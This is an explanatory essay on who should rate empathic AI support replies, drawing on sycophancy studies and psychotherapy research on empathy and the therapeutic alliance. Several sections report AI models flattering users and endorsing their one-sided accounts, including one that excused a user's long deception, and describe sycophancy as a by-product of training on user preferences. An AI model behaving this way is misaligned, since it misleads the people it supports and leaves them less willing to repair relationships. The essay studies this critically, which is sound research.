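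Asking recipients a better question would do more to solve the crowding problem. Two people may both give their supporter a 5 even though one's emotional intensity fell from 5 to 2 and the other's only from 5 to 4. ESConv's before-and-after question captures this difference, which the supporter rating doesn't show. The question is more limited for people who start with low intensity, since someone who starts at 2 can improve by only one point.

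## What can a favourable rating hide?

A good score for kindness or helpfulness doesn't show whether a reply also agreed with the person about who was to blame. That matters because people whose AI took their side in a quarrel rated it more highly than people whose AI disapproved, but were less willing to make up. Ratings of single messages also can't show the effect of reading the same kind of reply every night for a month.

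### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Suppose Ruth writes that her sister is staying silent to punish her. A reply could soothe her by acknowledging how much it hurts to be shut out. It could reframe the silence by suggesting that her sister may be grieving too. Or it could endorse Ruth's account by saying, "She's punishing you, and that's cruel." The third reply is just as sympathetic as the others, but it states as fact something that neither Ruth nor the person replying knows.

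Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured these three behaviours in GPT-5.6's replies to 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. The model answered each post three times: with no special instruction, as the person's close friend, and as their licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. Endorsement covered agreement with the person's guesses about motives or outcomes, agreement with their moral judgements, and language that intensified the emotion.

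The first three rows of the table show how far, in standard deviations, each instruction moved the scores from those of the default replies. The last two rows give lay readers' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, for a smaller set of 90 replies.

| | Default | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | – | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | – | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsement | – | +0.21 | −0.10 |
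| Helpfulness | 2.73 | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| Desirability | 2.77 | 2.93 | 2.67 |

Both instructions made the replies more soothing, but the friend instruction raised endorsement and the therapist instruction lowered it. Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to state a guess about motives or outcomes as fact, and 7 points more likely to share the person's moral judgement. They were not reliably more heated, so a reader looking for outrage would have missed these differences. The gap in endorsement was wider for people who were venting than for people who wanted advice.

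### What lay readers noticed

The lay readers were 94 US crowd workers. Each read one post and its three replies, without knowing that AI had written them. Friend and therapist replies differed in rated helpfulness by about 0.10 points (90% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.27), well within the half-point margin Chi and colleagues had chosen in advance for calling the two equivalent.

A developer who looked only at these averages wouldn't learn that one instruction made the model take sides more often. But the averages don't show that readers were indifferent to whether a reply took sides, because a strong reaction to a minority of replies can barely change an average. If taking sides raised a reply's helpfulness score by a full point, and friend replies took sides 13 percentage points more often, their average would rise by only 0.13, which a study of this size couldn't distinguish from zero.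 The difference in how often replies took sides may have been larger or smaller among the 30 posts these readers saw.

The same readers also filled in a simplified version of the scoring scheme, and they missed some endorsement even though they had been asked to look for it. Two raters from a university counselling programme had independently coded 60 of the replies. They agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, counting up to three different kinds per reply. A majority of the lay readers identified 18 of the 30, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). False alarms were less common than misses. Where both trained raters had found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay readers identified 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing, so they were only slightly worse at spotting endorsement than reframing.

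The trained raters are a weak standard for judging endorsement. Their weighted kappa was only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), compared with 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing. With agreement this modest, the two raters will have agreed on some findings by chance, and a lay reader who "missed" one of those may have been right.

The lay readers did better in another of the study's comparisons. Their average endorsement scores agreed with the trained raters' average at 0.41, about as well as the trained raters agreed with each other. Averaging inflates that agreement, though, and individual lay readers hardly agreed with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.08). A small group of lay readers therefore seems to pick up something about endorsement that each reader alone mostly misses.

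None of the 94 readers had written the posts, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure how the replies affected anyone. They think endorsing a distressing belief could entrench it, but showing that it does would take a different kind of experiment.

### Recipients prefer the AI that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. The researchers first tested 11 language models on posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed what the person had done in 51% of cases.

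In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. Some participants got an AI that endorsed their actions, and the others got one that disapproved. The table shows how much higher or lower the endorsed group scored on seven-point scales.

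| | Imagined disputes | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning to the adviser | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

The people discussing their own conflicts were recipients, and they rated the endorsing AI's responses about half a point higher. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. A developer choosing between the two AIs by recipients' ratings would therefore have picked the one that left people less willing to repair the conflict, so asking recipients doesn't solve the problem that Chi and colleagues found with observers.

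Training on such ratings could have the same effect. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng, calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on what users prefer.

Warmth doesn't seem to be the cause. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was friendly and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. As in the research on labels, people rated the reply lower when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

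Even the person who receives endorsement can find it hard to notice. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants found the endorsing and disapproving AIs equally objective. It also describes a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model wrote that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship, which endorsed them without using the words "you're right".

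Willingness to repair a relationship is an intention, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. The letters that participants wrote to the other person provide a little evidence of behaviour. 75% of people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

### Would a neutral AI have been better?

Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing AI with a disapproving one, so the gap may have arisen because the first hardened people or because the second softened them. They left out a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

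*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. These aren't the same outcomes as feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, but the result suggests that much of the difference in the earlier experiments may have come from the disapproving AI. Even then, the ratings would be no more trustworthy, because recipients gave lower scores to the AI that made them readier to apologise.

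Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with users of the neutral AI, users of the sycophantic one felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better straight afterwards, but their general emotional well-being was no better. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. The researchers had planned this satisfaction measure as exploratory, but no rating of the AI's replies would have revealed the difference.

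When another 500 people tried three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it had given the most useful advice.

The study by Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't establish that people need endorsement to feel understood. A second model removed validating and affirming language from the neutral AI's replies, so they may have been less soothing as well as less agreeable. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the therapist replies were the most soothing and the least endorsing. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't offer participants an AI that replied like that, which might have been as popular as the sycophantic one.

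### The same reply every night

A single rating also hides how similar AI replies are to one another. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, researchers divided supportive replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating and giving advice, and examined the order of these tactics. Crowd workers had rated the AI replies as more empathic than replies by people with psychology degrees (4.14 to 4.20 out of 5, depending on the model, against 3.71).

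Most of the AI replies followed one template. They might open by saying sorry, then paraphrase the problem and validate the person's feelings, then alternate between advice or information and more validation or encouragement. This template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of the human ones. The researchers had developed the template on those same replies, so they also tested it on replies from newer models and popular Reddit comments. It matched 60% to 83% of those AI replies and 6% of the human ones.

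These figures probably exaggerate how uniform AI support is in daily use. In the first set, every model had the same instructions and a 150-word limit, and none could learn a user's preferences over time. The template is also loose, since it has room for seven of the ten tactics and leaves out only questions, offers of personal help and stories about the writer's own life. In the new set, 68% of the Reddit comments included such a story, which must account for much of the contrast. Still, the models in the first set never told one and rarely asked a question, so someone who turned to them often would find the same things missing each time.

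Each crowd worker rated between four and eight replies, all to other people's posts and from a mixture of writers. Their scores therefore describe something close to a first encounter. Hiring more workers would make those scores more precise, but wouldn't show how people would rate a thirtieth encounter. If, for illustration, a reply lost 0.05 points each time a reader met the same pattern, an AI that started at 4.18 would fall below the human average of 3.71 after ten more replies. It would still score well above that average in every study of single messages.

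Repetition doesn't necessarily wear people out, though. In the three-week study, participants felt more understood by the AI from session to session, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Users of the exercise chatbot in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* also came to see it a little more favourably over several weeks, but people who disliked it may have stopped using it. A familiar pattern may be comforting, as a friend's usual phrases are.

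Stock wording can also help on a single occasion. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, one message lowered distress even though everyone who got it received the same text, whatever they had written. The comforting message was also standard and didn't lower distress, but recipients still rated it well.

The larger worry is that the effects of endorsement could accumulate. Chi and colleagues compare it with co-rumination, in which friends support each other while repeatedly going over the same grievance. One reply agreeing that Ruth's sister is punishing her may have little effect, but after thirty, Ruth may have stopped drafting the apology. A rater who saw only one of those replies would have found a kind message with one doubtful sentence.

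### When the person is right

Sometimes the person seeking support has been wronged, and a supportive reply should say so. For example, a woman might write that her partner reads her messages and threatens her when she sees friends. The reply "He's doing this to control you" states another person's motive as fact, so the scheme used by Chi and colleagues would count it as endorsement, while it would count a suggestion that he may be under stress as reframing. The endorsing reply is probably safer for her to read.

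The scheme describes what a reply does, not whether it was the right thing to write. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that moral agreement can help someone who has been treated unfairly, but their definition of one kind of endorsement refers to blind agreement with "unproven assumptions or irrational thoughts", which presumes that the person is mistaken. Endorsement also differs from flattery. If Ruth blames herself for the silence, a reply that agrees she is at fault endorses her view, while one that tells her she did nothing wrong counts toward reframing.

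The experiments on sycophancy have a similar weakness. When participants discussed their own conflicts, nobody heard the other side. Some participants must have been in the right, but the disapproving AI criticised them anyway. It isn't a harm for someone to become less willing to offer an apology they don't owe. The disputes from Reddit are clearer because a crowd of strangers had already judged the person to be at fault, and in those disputes willingness to repair the conflict fell further.

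Strangers are only one reasonable standard. Cheng and colleagues compared the AIs with people who had no stake in the dispute. In their reply to Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, they accept that the right amount of agreement depends on whether people want an adviser, an assistant or a neutral outside opinion. Ruth's oldest friend might take her side more readily than a stranger would, and might also be better able to tell her later that she had gone too far.

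Therapists have a good reason to avoid taking sides, since they usually hear only one person's account of a quarrel. But this caution is also a professional convention, and raters trained in it may mark down a reply for taking sides even when doing so would help. As when clinicians and peer supporters disagree about good practice, the trained rater's lower score doesn't prove that the reply helped less.

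Evidence is mixed for reframing, the alternative that clinicians tend to favour. Menzel (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested a one-session chatbot that helps people rethink a breakup. A week later, their distress had fallen about 0.7 standard deviations more than a control group's, and a smaller advantage remained after a month. In *Inter-brain coupling tracks emotional co-regulation*, a small study of people sharing emotional experiences, reframing by the listener did little for the speaker's mood, perhaps because the conversations were short. Neither result shows how reframing compares with endorsement (taking the person's side). To find out whether clinicians are right to rate endorsement lower, researchers would need to give people equally soothing replies with and without it, then follow up both those who had been wronged and those who hadn't.

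## Whose ratings predict that the person gets better?

In psychotherapy, clients who rate their therapist as more empathic tend to do better. Outside observers' ratings predict clients' progress nearly as well, and therapists' ratings of their own empathy somewhat less well, but these differences are small and could be due to chance. There is far less evidence about AI support, because most of the studies described so far collected ratings without measuring whether people got better. One study followed a chatbot's users for six weeks, but had 13 people left at the end.

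### Clients, observers and therapists

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, pooled 59 samples with 3,599 clients and found a correlation of 0.31 between measures of a therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.34). When Elliott and colleagues updated the analysis in 2018, with 82 samples and 6,138 clients, the correlation was 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33).

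Both figures combine ratings from different people. The 2011 analysis also gives them separately:

| Who judged the therapist's empathy | Sets of results | Correlation with outcome | How often the higher-rated of two cases does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 38 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Outside observer | 27 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Therapist | 11 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Nobody (accuracy test) | 5 | 0.08 | 53% |

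The last column is a conversion that assumes bell-shaped scores:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Of two clients picked at random, the one who gave the higher empathy rating will have the better outcome about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So even clients' own ratings are a weak guide to any one person's progress.

Researchers sometimes overstate how much better clients' ratings predict success. Vitinius, Tieden and colleagues write in *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* (2018) that two meta-analyses found patients' ratings significantly better at predicting success than therapists' or observers' ratings. But in the 2011 analysis, the differences were not significant. The website Mad in America also ranks client ratings first in its report on the 2018 update, but doesn't give the size of the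 difference.

A difference this small is very hard to confirm. A researcher would need two separate groups of about 2,700 clients each to have an 80% chance of telling a true correlation of 0.32 from one of 0.25. Together, those groups would be larger than the whole 2011 analysis. The correlations also varied widely from study to study, which makes the comparison harder.

Only the accuracy tests were clearly worse than clients' ratings at predicting improvement. In these tests, therapists fill in a questionnaire about symptoms or personality as they think the client would, and researchers count how often they are right. Five sets of results are weak evidence, but they suggest that knowing what someone feels does little good by itself. Someone could correctly guess that Ruth feels guilty about her sister and still write her a useless reply.

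The outcomes in these analyses include client satisfaction, which isn't a benefit in itself. Elliott and colleagues found slightly higher correlations for broad measures like this and point out that satisfaction overlaps with empathy. The correlation with symptoms alone is therefore probably a little weaker than 0.31.

### What the observers heard

Observers had less information than clients. In much of this research, trained raters listened to two to five minutes of a recorded session. Elliott and colleagues describe a client called Mark, who has severe anxiety. When his therapist says it is as if he doesn't even know himself anymore, Mark answers, "Yes! That's it." Anyone who heard that excerpt would probably rate the therapist highly. But Mark had also said several times that his parents might have something to do with his anxiety, and the therapist missed it at first. Mark was there when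 this happened, but a rater with a short excerpt might not hear it.

Short excerpts could explain the whole gap between clients and observers by making observers' ratings less reliable, which would weaken their correlation with improvement. If clients' ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and observers' ratings about 0.55, the same true correlation could appear as 0.32 for clients and 0.25 for observers.

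The observers heard Mark say "That's it", which gave them some evidence that he felt understood. A crowd worker or clinician who reads a single message to Ruth doesn't see her reaction. The observers' 0.25 is therefore stronger evidence for having outsiders rate conversations than for having them rate single replies, the method most studies of AI empathy use.

The 2011 analysis also doesn't show which outsiders to hire as raters. It puts all nonparticipants in one category, from trained raters to therapists' supervisors, so it doesn't compare clinicians with laypeople.

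### Oncologists who rated themselves

*Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* (Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues, 2020) compared how patients and oncologists rated the oncologist's empathy in 41 consultations at two Dutch hospitals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the patients, all women with incurable breast cancer, gave an average of 85, and the oncologists gave themselves 62. The two sets of ratings barely correlated (r = 0.12).

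For every ten points higher that a patient rated empathy, her anxiety fell by about seven points more on a 100-point scale, and her distress afterwards was about three points lower on a 50-point scale. The oncologists' ratings were not significantly related to either.

But the oncologists were rating themselves ("How much empathy did you express during the consultation?"), so they belong with the therapists in the table above, not with the outside observers. Hoffstädt and colleagues suggest that oncologists may be self-critical and their patients lenient. The study doesn't show how well an oncologist would judge a colleague's consultation. The researchers had audio recordings, so outside clinicians and laypeople could have rated the same conversations, which would have been a much more useful comparison for choosing raters.

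The patients' advantage is also less certain for anxiety than for distress. For the change in anxiety, the coefficients were −0.67 for patients' ratings and −0.34 for oncologists', each with a margin of error of about 0.65. Only the first is statistically significant, but the two could easily be equal. For distress, the coefficients were −0.32 and +0.08, with margins of about 0.16, a clear difference. However, the researchers measured distress only after the consultation, so women who were less distressed to begin with may simply have rated their doctors more kindly.

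### When one person answers both questionnaires

The main objection to the evidence for recipients' ratings is that when one person reports both the empathy and the outcome, their mood or habits in filling in scales can make the two look related. In the cancer study, patients rated the doctor's empathy and their own distress in the same questionnaire, which they filled in at home. A patient who felt calmer while filling it in might have remembered the doctor as warmer.

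A little of this goes a long way. Suppose a share *s* of the variation in both scores comes from the same irrelevant source, such as the person's mood that day. The observed correlation is then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1-s)\,r_{\text{true}} + s$$

With a true correlation of 0.25 and a shared 9%, the observed correlation is 0.32. That increase would be enough to produce the clients' lead over observers, even if clients had no better insight into what was helping them.

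This objection applies especially to the study by Vitinius and colleagues, which followed patients who had spent about nine weeks on a psychotherapy ward in Cologne. Between 10 and 38 months after leaving, the patients reported in a single survey how depressed they were and how empathic their therapist had been. Those who remembered more empathy had improved more since admission (a rank correlation of 0.24), but someone whose depression has returned might well remember the therapist as colder.

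One rating in the same study avoids this problem. Therapists rated how motivated patients were on arrival, and these ratings correlated at 0.37 with improvement in depression, as measured by the patients' own reports one to three years later. With fewer than 90 patients, the difference between 0.37 and 0.24 could be chance. Still, the result is some evidence that clinicians can tell who is likely to recover, which is a different skill from telling whether a reply will help.

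### Outcomes that somebody else reports

Research on the therapeutic alliance is a better test of the objection. The alliance is how well client and therapist work together, including their bond and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. It is broader than empathy, but the questionnaires overlap, with items such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare".

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 samples with about 30,000 clients. The overall correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.28, and it was almost the same in 23 studies of therapy over the internet. The paper then grouped the results by who had rated the alliance and, separately, by where the outcome measure came from. The figures for these groups are slightly lower than the overall one because they include a statistical adjustment.

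| Source | When this source rated the alliance | When this source supplied the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outside observer | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Therapist | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Other | 0.25 | 0.23 |

In the first column of figures, "Other" means partners, relatives and other participants. In the second, it means records such as dropout, days of sobriety and return to hospital.

The link hardly changes when someone other than the client supplies one of the two measures, and neither column contains a significant difference. If the link existed mainly because clients were reporting on themselves, it should be much weaker in those cases. By the formula above, a shared source of only about 4% would be enough to raise it from 0.22 to 0.25. The test isn't perfect, because Flückiger and colleagues don't separate the samples in which clients supplied both measures from those in which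 they supplied just one. The observer figures are also identical in the two columns, including the number of samples (66), which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Some studies used outcomes that a client's mood could hardly distort. In a family treatment for diabetes, clients' early alliance ratings correlated at 0.22 with a hemoglobin measure. In a programme for partner violence, the correlation with physical aggression was 0.17. The correlation was 0.10 with the time before depression returned, and −0.08 with a combined measure of weight gain and staying in treatment for anorexia. Each of these studies had between 65 and 107 clients, so the differences among them may be due to chance. Together, they suggest that the link is real but weaker than it appears in questionnaires. Across the whole meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.18 for dropout and 0.17 for risky behaviour, compared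 with 0.28 for a common depression questionnaire. However, many of the dropout and risk results came from people in addiction treatment, who may leave for reasons unrelated to the therapist.

Clients may rate a therapist highly because they have already started to improve, so early ratings are a safer guide to prediction. Alliance ratings from the first five sessions had a correlation of 0.22 with outcome, compared with 0.30 for ratings near the end of treatment. Flückiger and colleagues also cite studies that tracked clients from session to session and found that changes in the alliance were followed by changes in symptoms. Adjusting for how ill clients were at the start made no significant difference to the results.

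Shared reporting probably inflates recipients' ratings somewhat, but it doesn't fully account for their link with benefit. It may well explain why clients' ratings seem to predict outcomes better than observers' ratings do.

### What only one client sees

Clients of the same therapist can rate that therapist very differently. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* (van Benthem, Spijkerman and colleagues, 2025) used these differences to find out which part of a client's rating predicts a good outcome. The study included 203 people aged 13 to 23 who were in mental health or addiction treatment in the Netherlands, and their 61 therapists. Clients and therapists both rated the alliance right after the first session. Four months later, the researchers classified each client's outcome as good or poor, mostly from the client's own report of symptoms or days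 of drug use.

The analysis treats each client's rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{overall average} + \text{therapist} + (\text{client} + \text{match})$$

The therapist part of a rating is how far the average from that therapist's clients is above or below the study average. The client part is a person's tendency to rate any therapist high or low, and the match is anything specific to this client with this therapist. Suppose the average rating across the study is 42, and one therapist's clients average 40. If one of those clients gives a 50, the therapist part is −2, and the remaining +10 comes from the client and the match together. The researchers couldn't separate those two because each client saw only one therapist.

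Differences between therapists made up only 0.8% of the variation in clients' ratings and did not predict outcomes. The other 99.2% of the variation did predict them, with each extra point predicting about 10% higher odds of a good outcome (95% confidence interval 4% to 16%).

This is a problem for observers who rate a helper's general skill. They try to measure something that all the helper's clients would notice, but the useful information was in how clients differed. A reply can be skilful by any general standard and still be wrong for Ruth. Observers who see the whole conversation can pick up some of these differences, for example when one client opens up and another gives one-word answers. They have much less evidence if they see only the helper's words.

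This is also a problem for developers, even those who ask recipients for ratings. A developer who compares two chatbots by their average ratings relies on the equivalent of the therapist part, because averaging removes whatever is particular to each user. Evidence that satisfied clients do better doesn't show that the helper with the most satisfied clients is the better helper. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, for instance, users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood but did not gain in general well-being.

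The study found too little difference between therapists to rule out that such differences matter. The average therapist had 3.3 clients in the study and 14 had only one, and a single session may be too early for a therapist's skill to show. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, describe the wider findings on therapists' contribution as "somewhat mixed". The result for the client-specific part is firmer, since van Benthem and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier studies that divided ratings in the same way.

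Even so, the match may not have caused the improvement. A hopeful teenager might rate any therapist highly and also be more likely to recover. The rating would then predict the outcome even if the first session didn't cause it.

Therapists' ratings predicted little by themselves. About 44% of their variation came from some therapists giving all their clients higher ratings than others did, much like the differences in strictness among psychiatrists who rated AI replies. But in an earlier analysis from the same project, clients had about eight times the odds of a good outcome when they and their therapist both rated the alliance strong, compared with when both rated it weak. The two ratings may therefore be more useful together than either is alone.

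### Counting empathic sentences

A feature can be easy to count and have little to do with whether the person benefits. Raters agree closely about questions and advice, which makes countable features attractive to anyone who wants reliable scores.

*Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) tested one such feature, the empathic reflection, in which a therapist shares an understanding of what the client has said, as Mark's therapist did. Across 43 samples, the presence of reflections had virtually no relation to how effective therapy was, whether measured during the session, just after it or at the end of treatment. Elliott and colleagues distinguish reflections from the therapist's overall empathy, which does predict outcomes. They argue that a reflection's effect depends on its timing and delivery, and on whether the therapist adjusts when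 the client says it's wrong.

"That sounds very lonely" might comfort Ruth when she first mentions the silence, but if she has just asked how to word a message to her sister, it could feel like a way of avoiding her question. A rater who counts reflections gives it the same credit in both cases. Many AI replies paraphrase and validate almost by formula, so they would score well by this count.

Observers' ratings of the quality of a therapist's empathy did predict outcomes in the 2011 analysis. Comparing two meta-analyses is rough, but it suggests raters should judge how well a response fits the person, even though they will agree less about it.

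### An exercise coach with the empathy removed

In therapy research, it would be unethical to assign people to therapists known to lack empathy, so researchers mostly rely on correlations. But they can design a chatbot to show more or less empathy. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* compared three versions of a WhatsApp coach that encouraged inactive people to walk more. The first was instructed to avoid empathy, the second used GPT-4o's ordinary warmth, and the third also had a module that looked for signs of emotion and responded as health professionals might. Each participant used all three versions over six weeks, switching every week, and reported their steps after each conversation.

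| | No empathy | Ordinary | Extra empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rating of the coach's empathy | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Intention to follow its advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Reported daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in steps during the week | −96 | +82 | +99 |

Users barely noticed the differences in empathy, and many said so when interviewed. The paper's abstract associates the more empathic versions with a larger average increase in steps, and the last row is consistent with this, but none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The first and third versions differ by 195 steps, about two minutes' walk, and the margins of error range from about 800 to 1,350 steps.

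Two other results did reach significance. People's intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, grew faster with the extra-empathy version than with the no-empathy version, by about 0.08 points a week on a five-point scale. The p-values were 0.031 and 0.047, which is weak evidence in a study that ran many tests, and average intention was highest with the no-empathy version.

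Thirteen people are too few to prove much. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, roughly twice the typical correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome in therapy. Reliably detecting the typical correlation takes about 98 people. The study started with 33 people, and 18 didn't finish. Of those 18, about nine had their last conversation with the no-empathy coach, six with the ordinary one and three with the most empathic. Dropout has the advantage of reflecting what people did rather than what they said about themselves, but a split this uneven would still happen about one time in five if the version made no difference.

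As an outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the conversations with EPITOME and rated the no-empathy coach clearly lower on all three scales, a difference most users missed. The researchers conclude that lay users' ratings may underestimate the effect of empathy, since a warm tone could motivate people without their noticing it. That is possible, and it would mean that observers sometimes see something useful that recipients can't report. But it assumes the empathic versions worked better, which the step counts don't establish. The researchers also didn't compare Gemini's scores with users' steps, and those scores can't show how clinicians, peer supporters or crowd workers would have done as judges.

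Participants' step counts rose during the study whichever version of the coach they used. Some credited accountability, and one felt "pressured to do something because it will ask me again". Checking up on people may therefore help them in a way that empathy scales don't measure, no matter who does the rating.

### Why warm AI replies make the test harder

Ratings can't predict much when there is little difference between the helpers. Elliott and colleagues describe this problem in therapy research, and a larger study of AI support would face it too. In a 1973 study they cite, empathy had no significant correlation with outcome, but most of the therapists had scored below the minimum that researchers considered effective. They warn that a study with only highly empathic therapists could hide the effect in the same way.

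AI replies are often uniformly warm. If the ratings have only a fraction *u* of their usual spread, a correlation of *r* shrinks to

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With half the usual spread in empathy, the 0.28 correlation from therapy becomes 0.14, and a researcher would need about 400 recipients instead of 98 to detect it. A weak correlation in such a study wouldn't show that empathy is useless, because every reply might already have been warm enough. Including some deliberately plain replies, as the exercise study did, would restore the spread.

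Comparing groups of raters takes many more recipients. Suppose clinicians and crowd workers read the same AI conversations, the two groups' ratings correlate at 0.3, and the true correlations with recipients' later improvement are 0.32 for clinicians and 0.25 for crowd workers. A study would need about 2,000 recipients for an 80% chance of showing that one group predicts better. Researchers could easily get that many conversations from a popular chatbot, but they would also have to persuade 2,000 people to come back and report how they were doing.
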